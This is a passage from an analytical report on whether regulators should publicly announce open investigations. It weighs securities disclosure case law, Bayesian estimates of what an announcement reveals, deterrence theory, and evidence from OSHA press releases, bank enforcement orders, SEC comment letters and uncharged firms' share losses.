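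Lower courts had already applied similar reasoning to investigations. The film studio Lions Gate first heard from SEC investigators in September 2010, received subpoenas in 2011 and, according to its shareholders, received Wells notices in July 2012. It did not disclose the case publicly until March 2014, when it paid $7.5 million to settle. Its shares fell 3.2 percent on the news and more than 9 percent within days. In *Laborers Pension Trust Fund-Detroit & Vicinity v. Lions Gate Entertainment Corp* (2016), a federal judge in Manhattan dismissed the shareholders' lawsuit, writing that a government investigation, "without more, does not trigger a generalized duty to disclose" (quoted in the law firm Steptoe's *Judge Koeltl Movie Studio Had No Duty to Disclose Wells Notices*).

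Stuart and Denning describe an earlier case that Goldman Sachs won. The company had told investors that government agencies had asked it about a type of debt investment, but did not tell them when it later received a Wells notice. The judge did not find this misleading and held that a company need not predict a lawsuit unless it is "substantially certain to occur".

A company loses this protection when it says something that the investigation contradicts or badly undercuts. The fund manager Och-Ziff said in its filings that it was not subject to any proceedings it expected to have a material effect, while two federal agencies were investigating its deals in Africa. The court sided with the investors because the company had chosen to speak about investigations and had not done so accurately and completely.

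In *Noto v. 22nd Century Grp* (2022), the Second Circuit, a federal appeals court in New York, applied the same principle to a company whose filings had not mentioned investigations. 22nd Century Group, which modified tobacco plants, had told investors about weaknesses in its financial controls and later announced that it had fixed them. According to the investors, the SEC was investigating those weaknesses the whole time. The court held that the company should have disclosed this because reasonable investors would have wanted to know it to judge how serious the weaknesses were. The company made matters worse by later denying the investigation.

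The 22nd Century investigation came out when an online commentator published the SEC's refusal of a FOIA request for records on the company. The agency had refused because releasing the records could interfere with enforcement proceedings, which more or less confirmed that there were some. The shares fell 4.3 percent the next day. Blackburne and colleagues cite research showing that such refusals predict active investigations. Official secrecy therefore hides investigations better from ordinary shareholders than from professionals who know what to ask for.

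How much a company must disclose can depend on how far the investigation has gone. In December 2016 federal drug agents raided a Walmart store in Texas for records on two doctors who prescribed large quantities of opioids. Prosecutors widened their requests during 2017 and told the company in March 2018 that they intended to indict it. Walmart first disclosed the government investigations that June. Until then its reports had said that it disclosed any liability that was reasonably possible and might be material. The Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, found in *In re Walmart Inc. Securities Litigation* (2025) that this statement was not misleading, because investors had not shown that the investigation already amounted to such a liability. The judge wrote that Walmart disclosed it "once the contours of the investigation were clearer" (quoted in Claims Journal, 2025). The Justice Department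 decided against criminal charges in August 2018, but the shares still fell about 5 percent when ProPublica reported the story in 2020.

In January 2026 the Sixth Circuit narrowed the duty a little further. As the law firm Katten explains in *Half-Truths* (2026), the court held that the duty covers an omitted fact only if it has a "reasonably close fit" with what the company said. A company is therefore safer speaking in generalities than describing a specific problem. The law is stricter when a company sells new shares, because the offering documents must not leave out facts that the rules require. This now matters to AI developers that are going public.

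These disclosure duties all exist to protect investors. Customers and patients learn from a company's securities filings only incidentally, and a company without listed shares may never file any. Company disclosure is therefore a poor substitute for an announcement by the regulator when the public needs to know about an investigation for reasons other than the share price.

### How much an announcement tells the public

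An announcement is useful only if it should change people's minds about the company. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability in the light of new evidence, shows by how much. Let v be the share of firms that break the rule, h the share of violators that the regulator investigates, and f the share of compliant firms that it investigates anyway. Then

probability that an investigated firm is a violator = (v × h) ÷ (v × h + (1 − v) × f)

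Suppose that 5 percent of firms are violators, and that the regulator investigates 40 percent of violators and 5 percent of compliant firms. Out of 10,000 firms, it investigates 200 of the 500 violators and 475 of the 9,500 compliant firms. If the regulator announces these 675 investigations, the probability that a named firm is a violator rises sixfold, from 5 percent to about 30 percent, but about 70 percent of the named firms are compliant.

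The result depends heavily on how careful the regulator is before opening a case. In the table, v stays at 5 percent and h at 40 percent, and only the treatment of compliant firms changes.

| Share of compliant firms investigated | Violators under investigation | Compliant firms under investigation | Probability that an investigated firm is a violator |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 200 | 95 | 68% |
| 5% | 200 | 475 | 30% |
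| 10% | 200 | 950 | 17% |
| 20% | 200 | 1,900 | 10% |
| 40% | 200 | 3,800 | 5% |

In the last row, the public learns nothing from an announcement because the regulator is as likely to investigate a compliant firm as a violator. The effect of an announcement depends on the ratio of h to f. The ratio is 8 in the main example, so an announcement multiplies the odds of a violation by 8, whatever the odds were before. If people already thought the chance was 50 percent, perhaps because the company had admitted to irregularities in its accounts, the announcement raises it to 89 percent. Investors in China seem to have reasoned this way, since shares fell further where the accounts already looked manipulated.

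Nobody outside the SEC can calculate its real ratio, because the agency did not release the outcomes. But Blackburne and colleagues report that between 1992 and 2010 it closed about 45 percent of its preliminary inquiries without opening an investigation. Announcing inquiries rather than investigations would therefore name many more firms. If every inquiry that the SEC dropped concerned a compliant firm, the 675 investigations in the example would have started as about 1,230 inquiries, and the probability would be 16 percent instead of 30.

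Disclosure is more informative later in an investigation. Suppose that staff send Wells notices to 80 percent of the violators under investigation and 10 percent of the compliant firms. Then 160 violators and about 48 compliant firms receive one, and the probability that a firm with a notice is a violator rises to 77 percent. Investors would probably have learned much more from the notices that Lions Gate kept to itself than from the first request for documents.

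The strength of an investigation as evidence also depends on why the regulator chose the target. The largest tenth of listed companies accounted for 20 percent of the SEC's investigations, and the smallest tenth for 6 percent. The researchers suggest that the agency may focus on companies where misconduct would have the most victims. That is a sensible use of its staff, but if large companies are no more likely to break the rules than small ones, an investigation is weaker evidence against a large company than against a small one.

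*Wearing out the Watchdog* (Bonsall, Holzman and Miller, 2024) found that SEC offices with bigger backlogs were less likely to investigate companies that had corrected their published accounts. If a busy office skips its weakest cases, each investigation it announces is more informative. If it skips cases at random, each announcement is as informative as before, but there are fewer of them.

Either way, more violators escape notice, and the absence of an announced investigation becomes less reassuring. In the main example, 300 of the 9,325 firms that the regulator leaves alone are violators, so a firm with no investigation still has about a 3 percent chance of being a violator, only slightly below the original 5 percent. If the regulator announced every investigation, people might wrongly assume that any firm without one is safe.

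### Who can act on the news

Most current shareholders gain little from early disclosure, because the price falls almost as soon as the news is public and they can sell only at the lower price. Disclosure benefits people who would otherwise have bought at the old price during the months or years of secrecy, and their gain is roughly the current shareholders' loss. This makes trading fairer without making investors as a group much richer, although they may be more willing to invest if they believe that insiders have no advantage over them. Blackburne and colleagues provide good evidence that insiders have such an advantage, but their data do not show how investors would have fared if the SEC had announced its cases.

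Customers are in a different position because they can avoid a harm by leaving, instead of passing it to someone else. Whether to leave depends on the probability of a violation, the harm it would do and the cost of switching. Suppose a violation would cost a customer $100 and switching costs $20. Leaving is worthwhile if the chance of a violation is above 20 percent. In the main example, the announcement raises that chance from 5 to 30 percent, so the customer should leave. If the regulator investigates 10 percent of compliant firms, the chance rises to only 17 percent, so the customer should stay.

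Even weak evidence is enough to act on when the possible harm is an injury and the precaution is easy. A parent who reads that NHTSA has five reports about a magnetic chest clip can switch to a different clip with little trouble. This is probably a better justification for NHTSA's openness than transparency for its own sake.

Evidence that customers act on such news is indirect. The share-price losses that Armour and colleagues measured fell on companies that had wronged their own customers or investors, which suggests that shareholders expected some customers to leave. But the study didn't measure sales, and it covered announcements of findings, not of ongoing investigations.

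Victims and witnesses who learn of an investigation can help the regulator as well as themselves. Investigators can write to the customers and suppliers they know about, but an announcement also reaches people they do not, including some who had not realized that their bad experience was part of a pattern. NHTSA relies on thousands of complaints a month, so it is plausible that announcements bring in useful reports, but there seems to be no good measurement of how many. Some of the new reports would be mistaken, since people are quicker to blame a fault they have just read about. Investigators can partly correct for this by giving more weight to complaints made before the announcement.

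Early disclosure also lets other firms check whether they have the same fault. There is little direct evidence for this benefit either. The studies of spillovers between banks show that investors reprice a firm's peers, but they don't measure whether the peers changed anything. Unlike customers and shareholders, these firms don't need to know whom the regulator is investigating, so a notice that describes the suspected fault without naming anyone would serve them almost as well. The drawback, which the FCA raised about its crypto case, is that people will guess at the name and may guess wrong.

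## Whether publicity deters misconduct

The prospect of an announcement may keep some firms from breaking the rules. That benefit could outweigh what investors and customers gain from earlier warnings, because a prevented violation harms nobody. But publicity would deter very little if firms did not expect an announcement or did not think it would hurt them.

### What being named adds to the cost of a violation

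*Law, Public Enforcement of* (Polinsky and Shavell 2008) summarizes the economic theory of law enforcement, in which a firm breaks a rule if it gains more by doing so than it expects to lose. The expected loss is the penalty multiplied by the chance of having to pay it. If a firm can save $20 million by skipping a safety test and the regulator catches one such firm in four, only a fine above $80 million would deter it. If the law caps the fine at $40 million, the expected fine is $10 million, so the firm still gains by skipping the test.

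Publicity can make up the shortfall. If the firm also loses $50 million of business when the regulator names it, its expected loss rises to a quarter of $90 million, or $22.5 million, and it does better to run the test. Publicity appeals to regulators with low maximum fines or few inspectors because a press release costs almost nothing.

Publicity deters misconduct less when regulators make mistakes. Letting a violator off lowers the expected penalty for breaking a rule, and naming a compliant firm makes obeying the rule less worthwhile. *Wrongful Convictions Do Lower Deterrence* (Garoupa and Rizzolli, 2012) gives a simple example. If offenders face a 50 percent chance of a $50 fine, the expected fine is $25, which deters anyone who would gain less than that. If innocent people also face a 10 percent chance of the same fine, obeying the law costs them $5 on average. Breaking the law then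 costs only $20 more than obeying it, so someone who would gain $22 is no longer deterred.

The economist Henrik Lando argued in *Does Wrongful Conviction Lower Deterrence?* that wrongful convictions do not weaken deterrence for crimes such as murder. Someone who decides not to kill a person cannot be convicted of that murder, because it never happened, and people risk being blamed for a murder somebody else committed whether or not they commit one themselves. Garoupa and Rizzolli reply that each time a court convicts the wrong person, the real culprit goes free, which does weaken deterrence. The dispute matters less for regulation, where the question is usually whether a firm broke a rule rather than which firm did.

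The same reasoning applies to announcing investigations. Let C be what a firm loses in sales, funding and market value when the regulator names it. As before, h is the share of violators that the regulator investigates and f is the share of compliant firms that it investigates anyway. A violator expects to lose h × C from publicity, and a compliant firm expects to lose f × C. Only the difference gives a firm a reason to comply:

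deterrence from publicity = (h − f) × C

Suppose the regulator investigates 40 percent of firms that commit violations, and announcing an investigation costs a firm $100 million. A $5 billion company would lose that much if its shares fell by 2 percent, roughly the fall in European companies' shares after dawn raids. If the regulator also investigates 5 percent of compliant firms, publicity adds $35 million to the expected cost of a violation, on top of any fine. If it investigates 35 percent of them, publicity adds only $5 million, although each announcement still costs the firm $100 million.

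In practice, each announcement would probably hurt less, because customers and investors should take less notice if many of the named firms are compliant. *Wrongful Convictions, Deterrence, and Stigma Dilution* makes this point about criminal records, which carry less stigma when more of the people who have one are innocent. The next table compares a fixed loss of $100 million with a loss that depends on the public's estimate of guilt. In the second case, a firm loses $100 million multiplied by the probability that it is a violator, calculated with Bayes' rule on the assumption that 5 percent of firms break the rules.

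| Share of compliant firms investigated | Deterrence if every announcement costs $100 million | Cost of an announcement if the public weighs the odds | Deterrence in that case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | $39 million | $65 million | $25 million |
| 5% | $35 million | $26 million | $9 million |
| 10% | $30 million | $14 million | $4 million |
| 20% | $20 million | $6 million | $1 million |
| 40% | $0 | $0 | $0 |

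If the public considers how likely an investigated firm is to be a violator, deterrence falls by about two-thirds as the share of compliant firms investigated rises from 1 to 5 percent. The regulator's accuracy in choosing targets then matters more than how prominently it announces them. But accuracy alone is not enough. If a regulator investigates 2 percent of violators and 0.1 percent of compliant firms, naming a firm gives the public strong evidence against it, since violators are 20 times as likely to be named. Yet violating raises a firm's chance of being named by only 1.9 percentage points, so the threat is small.

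The formula also leaves out what happens if the regulator waits for a finding. It still publicizes the violators it catches, so early disclosure changes the outcome only for firms whose cases it later drops. Let C now be the lasting damage to a firm from a disclosed investigation that is later dropped. Suppose the regulator drops half of its investigations of violators, for lack of evidence or staff, and all of its investigations of compliant firms. A violator then has a 20 percent chance of being investigated and having the case dropped. If 5 percent of compliant firms are investigated, early disclosure adds 15 percent of C to the cost of a violation. If 20 percent are investigated, it adds nothing. If 30 percent are investigated, it reduces the cost of a violation by 10 percent of C, so firms have less reason to comply than if the regulator had waited.

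Early disclosure therefore adds to deterrence only when a violator is more likely to be investigated and escape punishment than a compliant firm is to be investigated at all. If a firm recovers completely once the case closes, C is zero and early disclosure hardly affects its decision. Someone who believes that dropped cases do no lasting harm thus has little reason to claim that early disclosure strongly deters firms that think this way.

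Firms act on the risks they perceive, and few managers know h or f. An announcement may remind them that the regulator is active, which could raise their estimate of the chance of being caught. The announcement may also make compliant firms overcautious. Polinsky and Shavell note that when innocent parties risk punishment, some take excessive precautions and others give up useful activities.

### Naming workplaces that broke safety rules

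The best evidence that publicity changes behavior comes from the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the US workplace safety regulator. In 2009 its headquarters told regional offices to issue a press release whenever an inspection led to penalties above a cutoff of $40,000 or $45,000, depending on the region. The offices sent the releases to local newspapers and trade publications. *Regulation by Shaming* (Johnson, 2020) used the cutoff to estimate how the publicity affected other employers.

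Johnson compared cases just above the penalty cutoff with cases just below it. Comparing all publicized workplaces with unpublicized ones would have been misleading because OSHA publicized the worst offenders. Only about 1 percent of roughly 150,000 inspections led to penalties above the cutoff. A factory with $41,000 in penalties is probably much like one with $39,000, but OSHA was considerably more likely to issue a press release about it. Employers couldn't have tried to stay just below the cutoff because OSHA had not made the rule public. In an earlier version of the paper, Johnson (2017) checked that penalties did not bunch on either side of the cutoff and that workplaces on both sides were otherwise similar.

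He then compared inspections over the next three years at other workplaces in the same sector within five kilometers. Inspectors found 0.45 fewer violations per inspection near workplaces just above the cutoff than near those just below it. OSHA did not follow its own rule strictly, so crossing the cutoff raised the chance of a press release by only 26 percentage points. Dividing 0.45 by 0.26 gives the effect of a release, about 1.7 fewer violations per inspection. Inspectors found an average of 2.36 violations per inspection near workplaces below the cutoff, so a press release reduced violations by 73 percent.

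Johnson's result held when he counted only inspections that OSHA had planned in advance, so publicity did not merely change which workplaces people complained about. He found no effect at made-up cutoffs or at workplaces in other sectors. Serious accidents fell too. OSHA opened 47 percent fewer inspections in response to deaths or multiple hospitalizations near workplaces with penalties above the cutoff, although such accidents are rare and this estimate is less certain.

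The effect of OSHA's press releases weakened with distance. Insurance Journal's *How Shaming Works to Improve Workplace Safety* (2020) gives the reduction as about 36 percent within 10 kilometers and about 30 percent within 50. Johnson calculated that OSHA would need 210 additional inspections to match the improvement from one press release. The 2017 version estimated at least 40 inspections, but it left out workplaces more than five kilometers away.

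Johnson also examined why employers responded. If managers had used the releases to learn what inspectors were looking for, the violations they described should have fallen most, but other violations fell at least as much. The strength of local labor unions mattered far more. The American Economic Association's *Regulation by shaming* (2020) explains that workplaces improved where unions were strong but not where they were weak, probably because publicity helps workers most when they have the bargaining power to use it. In a presentation, Johnson (2022) added that the effect was larger in areas with robust local newspapers. Publicity therefore seems to deter misconduct when people who hear about it can penalize the employer.

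The 73 percent figure is a poor guide to what announcing open investigations would achieve, because OSHA's releases announced findings. Each described the violations an inspector had found and the penalty imposed. A workplace with no violations had almost no chance of being named, so f was close to zero. Workers at neighboring plants also learned from the releases which hazards to ask about, whereas a notice of an open investigation may give them little beyond a name and a subject.

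Some employers complained that even OSHA's press releases came too early. They said the releases presented citations as final, although companies can contest citations and sometimes win, and that the Labor Department, OSHA's parent, issued no updates when citations were withdrawn. The department noted that releases stayed online even after citations had been reversed. According to a law firm's commentary on JD Supra, it told its agencies to hold press releases until legal proceedings had ended, except in extraordinary circumstances. The restriction did not last, and OSHA's *News Releases* for August 2026 include one about a brick manufacturer cited for exposing workers to silica, with a proposed fine of $496,000.

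### Making bank orders public

Publicity can also change how regulators behave. US bank regulators gained the power to issue formal orders against weak or badly run banks in 1966, but they generally kept the orders secret for more than two decades. In 1985 the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, which insures bank deposits, proposed to publish them. Only 57 of the 768 comments it received were in favor, and banks warned that publication could cause runs. Congress required publication in 1989, during the savings and loan crisis, in which hundreds of lenders failed.

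*Observing Enforcement* (Kleymenova and Tomy, 2022) compares orders issued to banks before and after the law. Kleymenova and Tomy identified the secret orders from notices that the law required regulators to publish whenever they ended an order, including orders issued secretly years earlier. Each notice gave the bank's name and the order's original date.

The study found that after the 1989 disclosure law, bank regulators issued more orders, acted sooner and relied more on signals that outsiders could also see. Chicago Booth's *Banking Regulators Operate Differently under Public Scrutiny* gives figures from a working-paper version of the study. Before the law, a bank with many bad loans (at the 75th percentile) was 1.48 times as likely to receive an order as a bank with few (at the 25th). Afterward, it was 1.75 times as likely. Orders also became 46 percent longer and harder to read, and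 they used more standard phrases.

Press attention seems to explain part of the change. In counties with more newspapers for their population, regulators became 40 percent more likely to issue an order than before the law, and they acted 31 percent faster. Kleymenova and Tomy think regulators were protecting their reputations, since an agency looks bad if a bank fails after visible trouble and the public record shows the agency did nothing. The estimates changed considerably between drafts, so the direction of these effects is more reliable than their size.

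Depositors also reacted. An early draft of *Regulators' Disclosure Decisions* (Kleymenova and Tomy, 2019) estimated that total deposits at banks under a public order fell by 3.2 to 7 percent relative to those at banks under secret orders, and that uninsured deposits fell sharply. A later draft (Kleymenova and Tomy, 2021) found that the loss of uninsured deposits was greatest where newspapers had covered the order.

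Banks that received public orders improved their capital, which absorbs losses, and the quality of their loans. Yet according to Chicago Booth, they were also 36 to 45 percent more likely to fail than banks under secret orders had been, and they failed nearly nine months earlier. Publicity may have driven out deposits and brought down banks that might have recovered. But the 2019 draft also found that failing banks were less likely to receive an order before the law. If regulators began issuing orders to hopeless cases that they would once have left alone, more of the banks under orders would fail even if publicity did no damage. Some earlier failures may also have been beneficial, because a bank that is going to fail anyway often loses more money the longer it stays open. Kleymenova and Tomy's main results held when they tested whether the crisis or competition from savings banks could explain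 them, but those tests do not settle why the banks failed.

The change in regulators' behavior is probably the most useful part of this research for an agency considering early disclosure. An agency that knows its investigations will be public may open more of them, which raises a violator's chance of being caught. It may also favor cases that look bad from outside over cases its own staff think are serious. If many of the extra cases involve compliant firms, their chance of being investigated rises too, and deterrence could stay the same or even fall.

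The 1989 law covered only final orders, which regulators usually issued only after quieter methods had failed. The research therefore does not measure the effect of publicizing an ordinary bank examination. It also does not show whether banks that had received no order became more careful.

### Publishing questions before any finding

A 2004 change at the SEC is closer to early disclosure because it made scrutiny public without any finding of wrongdoing. SEC staff review each listed company's reports at least once every three years and send a comment letter if they have questions or want more detail. Until 2004, outsiders could get the letters only through a Freedom of Information Act request. That year the SEC unexpectedly announced that it would publish them all.

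Duro, Heese and Ormazabal (2019) studied the change in *The Effect of Enforcement Transparency*, which they summarize on the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance. They collected letters about annual reports from 1998 to 2013, using information requests to get the older ones. They measured how strongly a company's share price responded to its earnings announcements, because investors react more to figures they trust. They compared the 360 days before a review began with the 360 days after.

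The response to earnings rose by about 10 percent when the letters were public and did not change noticeably when they were private. After public reviews, companies also made fewer accounting adjustments that depend on managers' judgment, were less likely to correct their accounts later, and wrote longer explanations. The effect was stronger when the letters raised more substantive points and at companies with large long-term institutional investors, who have the most reason to read the letters.

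The effect of publishing the SEC's review letters looks like good evidence that publicity can improve behavior before a regulator has found anything wrong, but it does not show that being named deters misconduct. Every listed company goes through these reviews, whether or not it has done anything wrong, so a review by itself carries no stigma. The benefit must come from the letters' content, since investors could read the SEC's questions and the company's answers, and managers knew that they would. An announcement that names a firm and says little else would lack this content. The SEC also publishes the letters after a review has ended, while disclosing an ongoing investigation would name the firm before the regulator had finished.

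Publication also changed the SEC's work. Letters became shorter and covered fewer topics, while the agency assigned relatively more supervisors, so Duro and colleagues could not tell how much of the improvement came from investors and how much from more careful staff. Boston College's *Greater SEC transparency leads to better enforcement and worthier shareholder suits* quotes the accounting researcher Amy Hutton, who studied the same change and concluded that transparency "effectively changes the behavior of regulators". However, *Regulatory Transparency and Regulators' Effort* (2024) cites earlier work on consumer inspections suggesting that officials may become less strict when their results are public, to avoid confrontations with the firms they inspect.

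Publishing regulators' questions could also backfire if companies read the letters sent to their competitors, work out what the SEC cares about and cut corners elsewhere. Duro and colleagues raise this possibility, but their results suggest that it was not the main effect. Johnson's finding that employers also fixed hazards that the press releases had not mentioned suggests the same.

None of this research measures the deterrent effect of announcing open investigations. Johnson studied citations, Kleymenova and Tomy studied final orders, and the SEC's letters are routine questions to every company. To measure the effect, researchers would need a regulator that started or stopped announcing investigations, and a count of violations that did not depend on what the regulator chose to investigate. OSHA's planned inspections gave Johnson such a count, but most regulators have nothing similar.

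An environmental enforcement study that Johnson cites gives some reason to doubt that disclosing an investigation would deter misconduct. Shimshack and Ward (2005) found that when the US Environmental Protection Agency inspected a plant and fined it, violations fell substantially across the state. Inspections that ended without a fine had no detectable effect on other plants. The comparison isn't exact, because an announced investigation is more visible than an ordinary inspection. Still, the result suggests that firms respond more to the outcome of a case than to the investigation itself.

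### Whether firms stop reporting their own faults

Publicity could also make misconduct harder to find, because regulators depend on firms to report their own mistakes, hand over documents and answer questions frankly. Polinsky and Shavell explain that an agency should set the fine for self-reporting slightly below what a silent firm expects to pay on average. Firms will then report, and deterrence will be almost the same. The agency saves the cost of finding the violation, and early notice may limit the harm, as when a company reports an oil spill in time for crews to contain it.

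Announcing investigations can discourage firms from reporting their own faults. Suppose a firm discovers a fault in its product that the regulator has a 10 percent chance of finding by itself. The fine would be $50 million and the publicity would cost another $100 million, so staying silent costs $15 million on average. The regulator offers to reduce the fine to $4 million if the firm reports the fault. Reporting is then cheaper than staying silent if the regulator keeps the report confidential, but it costs $104 million if the regulator announces an investigation whenever a firm reports. In this example, the firm will come forward only if it thinks the chance of an announcement is below 11 percent.

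There is little direct evidence that publicity makes firms less cooperative. The law firm that wrote about the Labor Department's press releases said that the releases often hardened employers' positions and made settlements more difficult, because a company that has already suffered the publicity has less to lose by fighting. That is plausible, but it is the impression of lawyers who seem sympathetic to employers, and they gave no figures. Kleymenova and Tomy mention a theoretical argument that banks facing higher funding costs or runs will be less willing to cooperate with their regulators, but they did not measure cooperation.

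The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) tries to reduce the risk that people will hide safety problems for fear of exposure or punishment. In 1975 it set up a scheme for pilots and others to report near misses and mistakes, and soon handed it to NASA, which cannot fine anyone or suspend a pilot's license. NASA removes the names before it shares the reports or publishes them in a searchable database. The FAA has agreed not to use the reports for enforcement, except those about accidents and crimes. It also generally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the pilot reported it within ten days.

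The scheme's design shows what its founders believed about confidentiality, but not how many reports the scheme would lose without it. Companies also have different incentives. A pilot who reports a mistake risks losing a license and a livelihood, but knows that colleagues may make the same mistake. A company has lawyers and may have to answer to its shareholders. Other people inside it usually know about the fault, and some of them may tell the regulator even if the company doesn't.

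The law can make reporting compulsory, as recent AI incident-reporting laws do. In aviation, operators must notify US accident investigators immediately after a crash, whatever the publicity. But a legal duty works only if firms expect to be caught when they ignore it. In the example above, where reporting costs the firm $104 million and concealment has a 10 percent chance of being discovered, the extra penalty for concealment would have to exceed $890 million for reporting to be the cheaper choice. If the chance of discovery were 70 percent, no extra penalty would be needed. Mandatory reporting is therefore most effective for events that outsiders can see, such as an injury or a long outage. It is least effective for near misses and for faults that only the company's own staff have noticed, where confidential reporting is most useful.

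A regulator could announce investigations that begin with complaints, inspections or news reports and keep confidential those that begin with a firm's own report. This would give firms more reason to come forward than keeping every investigation confidential would. With no publicity, staying silent would cost the firm in the example $5 million on average, and reporting would cost $4 million. If the regulator names only the firms it catches, staying silent costs $15 million and reporting still costs $4 million. But the public would hear nothing about some of the faults that firms considered serious enough to report, unless the regulator published them without names, as NASA does.

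## What happens to firms that are investigated and never sanctioned

Early disclosure matters most to firms whose cases the regulator later drops. There are many such firms, and in some datasets they are the large majority of those investigated.

### How many cases end without a finding

The US figures come from researchers who used information requests to get records of cases the SEC had never made public. *Is "Not Guilty" the Same as "Innocent"?* (Solomon and Soltes, 2021) covers the SEC's investigations of possible financial fraud at listed companies that began between 2002 and 2005. There were 618 investigations at 587 companies, and 25 percent led to enforcement, according to Today's General Counsel's *Moral* (2019). A later study covers 4,754 investigations between 1983 and 2016. One of its researchers estimates in George Mason University's *Even if it goes nowhere, an SEC investigation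 will cost you* (2026) that about 20 percent ended in a penalty. The two figures count slightly different things, since the SEC can bring a case without imposing a penalty, but both imply that it drops at least three investigations for every one it pursues to the end.

The most quoted British figure comes from the chairman of the House of Lords Financial Services Regulation Committee, who said in February 2025 that, according to the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), 56 percent of its investigations ended with no further action. He also cited the FCA as saying that its investigations lasted three to four years on average. Clyde & Co's *The Financial Conduct Authority's (FCA's) updated Enforcement Guide* (2025) quotes his conclusion that the FCA's plan to name more firms could unfairly damage the reputations of half the firms it investigated. The FCA abandoned the plan in March 2025.

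The share of investigated firms that are never sanctioned could be higher or lower than 56 percent, because the FCA counts "operations" rather than firms. One operation can cover several firms and individuals, and some involve no firm at all. On March 31, 2026, the FCA had 127 open operations involving 218 individuals and 108 firms. If it sanctions one party out of five, the operation presumably counts as ending in enforcement, and the statistics don't show that the other four were not sanctioned.

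The FCA's *Enforcement data*, published in July 2026, shows that it took no further action in 16 of the 36 operations it closed in the year to March 2026 (44 percent), down from 42 of 81 (52 percent) the year before. In 2024 the trade body TheCityUK, which represents British financial firms, cited an FCA estimate of about 65 percent. The law firm Linklaters, in *FCA releases latest stats on enforcement*, connects the latest rate with the FCA's policy of reserving full investigations for the most serious suspicions. That may be right, but with only 36 closures, the fall from 52 to 44 percent could easily be due to chance.

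The rate of investigations closed without action also depends on when an agency clears its backlog. The *Financial Times* found that the FCA had closed about 100 investigations without action since 2023 in an effort to clear old cases, according to Mondaq's *FCA Enforcement Watch and beyond*. Such an effort raises the rate temporarily. Newer cases should eventually give a better picture, but most are still open. Of the 12 criminal investigations that the FCA opened between March 2023 and February 2026, 11 were still open at the end of that period and one had closed without action, according to the FCA's *Information on civil and criminal investigations* (2026).

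### What disclosure cost companies the SEC never charged

Solomon and Soltes used SEC records to compare companies that told investors about an investigation with companies that kept quiet. About 54 percent disclosed. Their main result is that, among companies the SEC never charged, the shares of those that disclosed did 11.7 percent worse over the following year than those of companies that stayed silent. The 2019 working paper put the gap at 12.7 percent after a year and 6.7 percent after two months.

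Companies that disclosed were also more likely to face a shareholder class action, and their chief executives were more likely to leave. Benefits Canada puts the increase in departures at 13.8 percentage points by the end of the following year, which summaries usually understate as "14 percent more likely". If 15 percent of chief executives would normally have left in that time, about 29 percent would have left at companies that disclosed. The effect did not depend on how the investigation ended.

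Shares also did worse after a prominent disclosure, such as a press release, than after a mention in a filing. Solomon told IR Impact's *IR papers* (2019) that managers may sometimes be too willing to share bad news. The same article made the common mistake of calling the uncharged companies "exonerated". The SEC had closed their cases without action but had not declared any of them innocent.

The working paper found that markets had "some ability" to identify the investigations that would end in sanctions. Soltes told Benefits Canada that investors could do this when a company was also correcting its published accounts. They could then see what kind of misconduct the SEC suspected and roughly how large it was. Without that detail, they had little basis for telling a company with a serious problem from one with a minor problem, so they marked down the shares of both.

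### Whether disclosure caused the loss

Companies did not choose at random whether to disclose. US law pushes managers to disclose an investigation that is important to investors, so companies with serious problems should be overrepresented among those that did. A company that has just admitted its accounts were wrong, for example, can hardly avoid discussing the SEC, and its shares would probably have done badly over the next year even if it had kept the investigation secret.

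Solomon and Soltes partly addressed this problem by studying only companies under investigation for the same broad type of misconduct, rather than comparing suspects with ordinary companies. They also left out companies that the SEC charged, which removed many of the worst cases from both groups. If underlying trouble explained everything, returns should be similar whether a company disclosed its investigation in a line of a quarterly report or in a press release, but they differed. However, managers choose how to disclose the news, and they are more likely to issue a press release when the news is big.

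As a rough calculation, suppose that disclosure has no effect of its own and that companies with serious hidden trouble trail the others by 25 percent over the year, about the average fall Karpoff and colleagues found when a company gave its first sign of false accounting. Selection would then explain the whole 11.7 percent gap only if troubled companies were 47 percentage points more common in the disclosing group, for example 60 percent against 13 percent. That seems unlikely once the charged companies are excluded. A difference of 15 points is much more plausible, and it would explain a little under 4 points of the gap.

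It is also unclear when the two-month gap starts. Press summaries measure it from the day of disclosure, but the working paper's abstract, which the University of Sydney posted for a 2019 talk, measures it from the day the investigation began. Companies that stayed silent have no disclosure date to measure from. Blackburne and colleagues report that the companies in this sample that disclosed took a median of 64.5 days to do so. If the two-month gap also starts when the investigation opened, about half of the disclosing companies had not yet said anything when it reached 6.7 percent, so disclosure could not have caused any fall in their shares up to that point.

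The 11.7 percent is therefore probably an upper limit on the effect of disclosure on these companies, though the true figure is unlikely to be zero. Shares also fell by around 2 to 3 percent within days of European dawn raids and British competition announcements, too quickly for slow underlying decline to explain the drop.

The lawyer Dan Goelzer, quoted in Dunshee's *Voluntary Disclosures of SEC Investigations* (2019), thinks companies should ignore the study when deciding whether to disclose, because the circumstances behind fraud investigations vary so much. Regulators face a slightly different difficulty in applying it, because the study compared companies that disclosed an investigation with others that investors wrongly assumed were not under investigation. If the regulator named every target, that second group would not exist, and the named companies would include many whose managers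 had thought the matter too small to mention. The average loss would probably be smaller, but far more companies would suffer a loss. Soltes is uneasy that the present arrangement penalizes more open companies, but he also thinks compulsory disclosure might make regulators hesitate to open investigations.

### Whether the loss reverses when the case closes

Investors who cannot tell weak cases from strong ones have to discount every investigated company. The companies in Karpoff and colleagues' study, all of which faced charges, lost 38 percent of their value on average, or roughly 29 percent excluding the part that only corrected prices inflated by false accounts. If a quarter of investigations end in charges, a fair discount for an investigated company would be between 7 and 10 percent, which is close to the gap Solomon and Soltes measured. Much of that gap could then be an ordinary discount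 for uncertainty, which an uncharged company should recover when the SEC drops the case.

The study cannot show whether that happens. SEC investigations last just over three years on average, so most of these companies were presumably still under investigation after one year. Soltes describes the effect as longer-term, and a year is longer than the few days an event study usually covers, but it is only about the first third of a typical investigation.

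The loss might persist partly because investors may never learn that the case is over. According to Morgan Lewis' *US Securities and Exchange Commission Announces Important Revisions to Enforcement Manual* (2026), the SEC sends termination notices to people named in its formal order, people it invited to answer proposed charges, anyone who asks for one, and people who reasonably believed that staff were considering a case against them. But the notices are private. A company that publishes one reminds people of a suspicion they may have forgotten, and the notice does not clear the company of wrongdoing.

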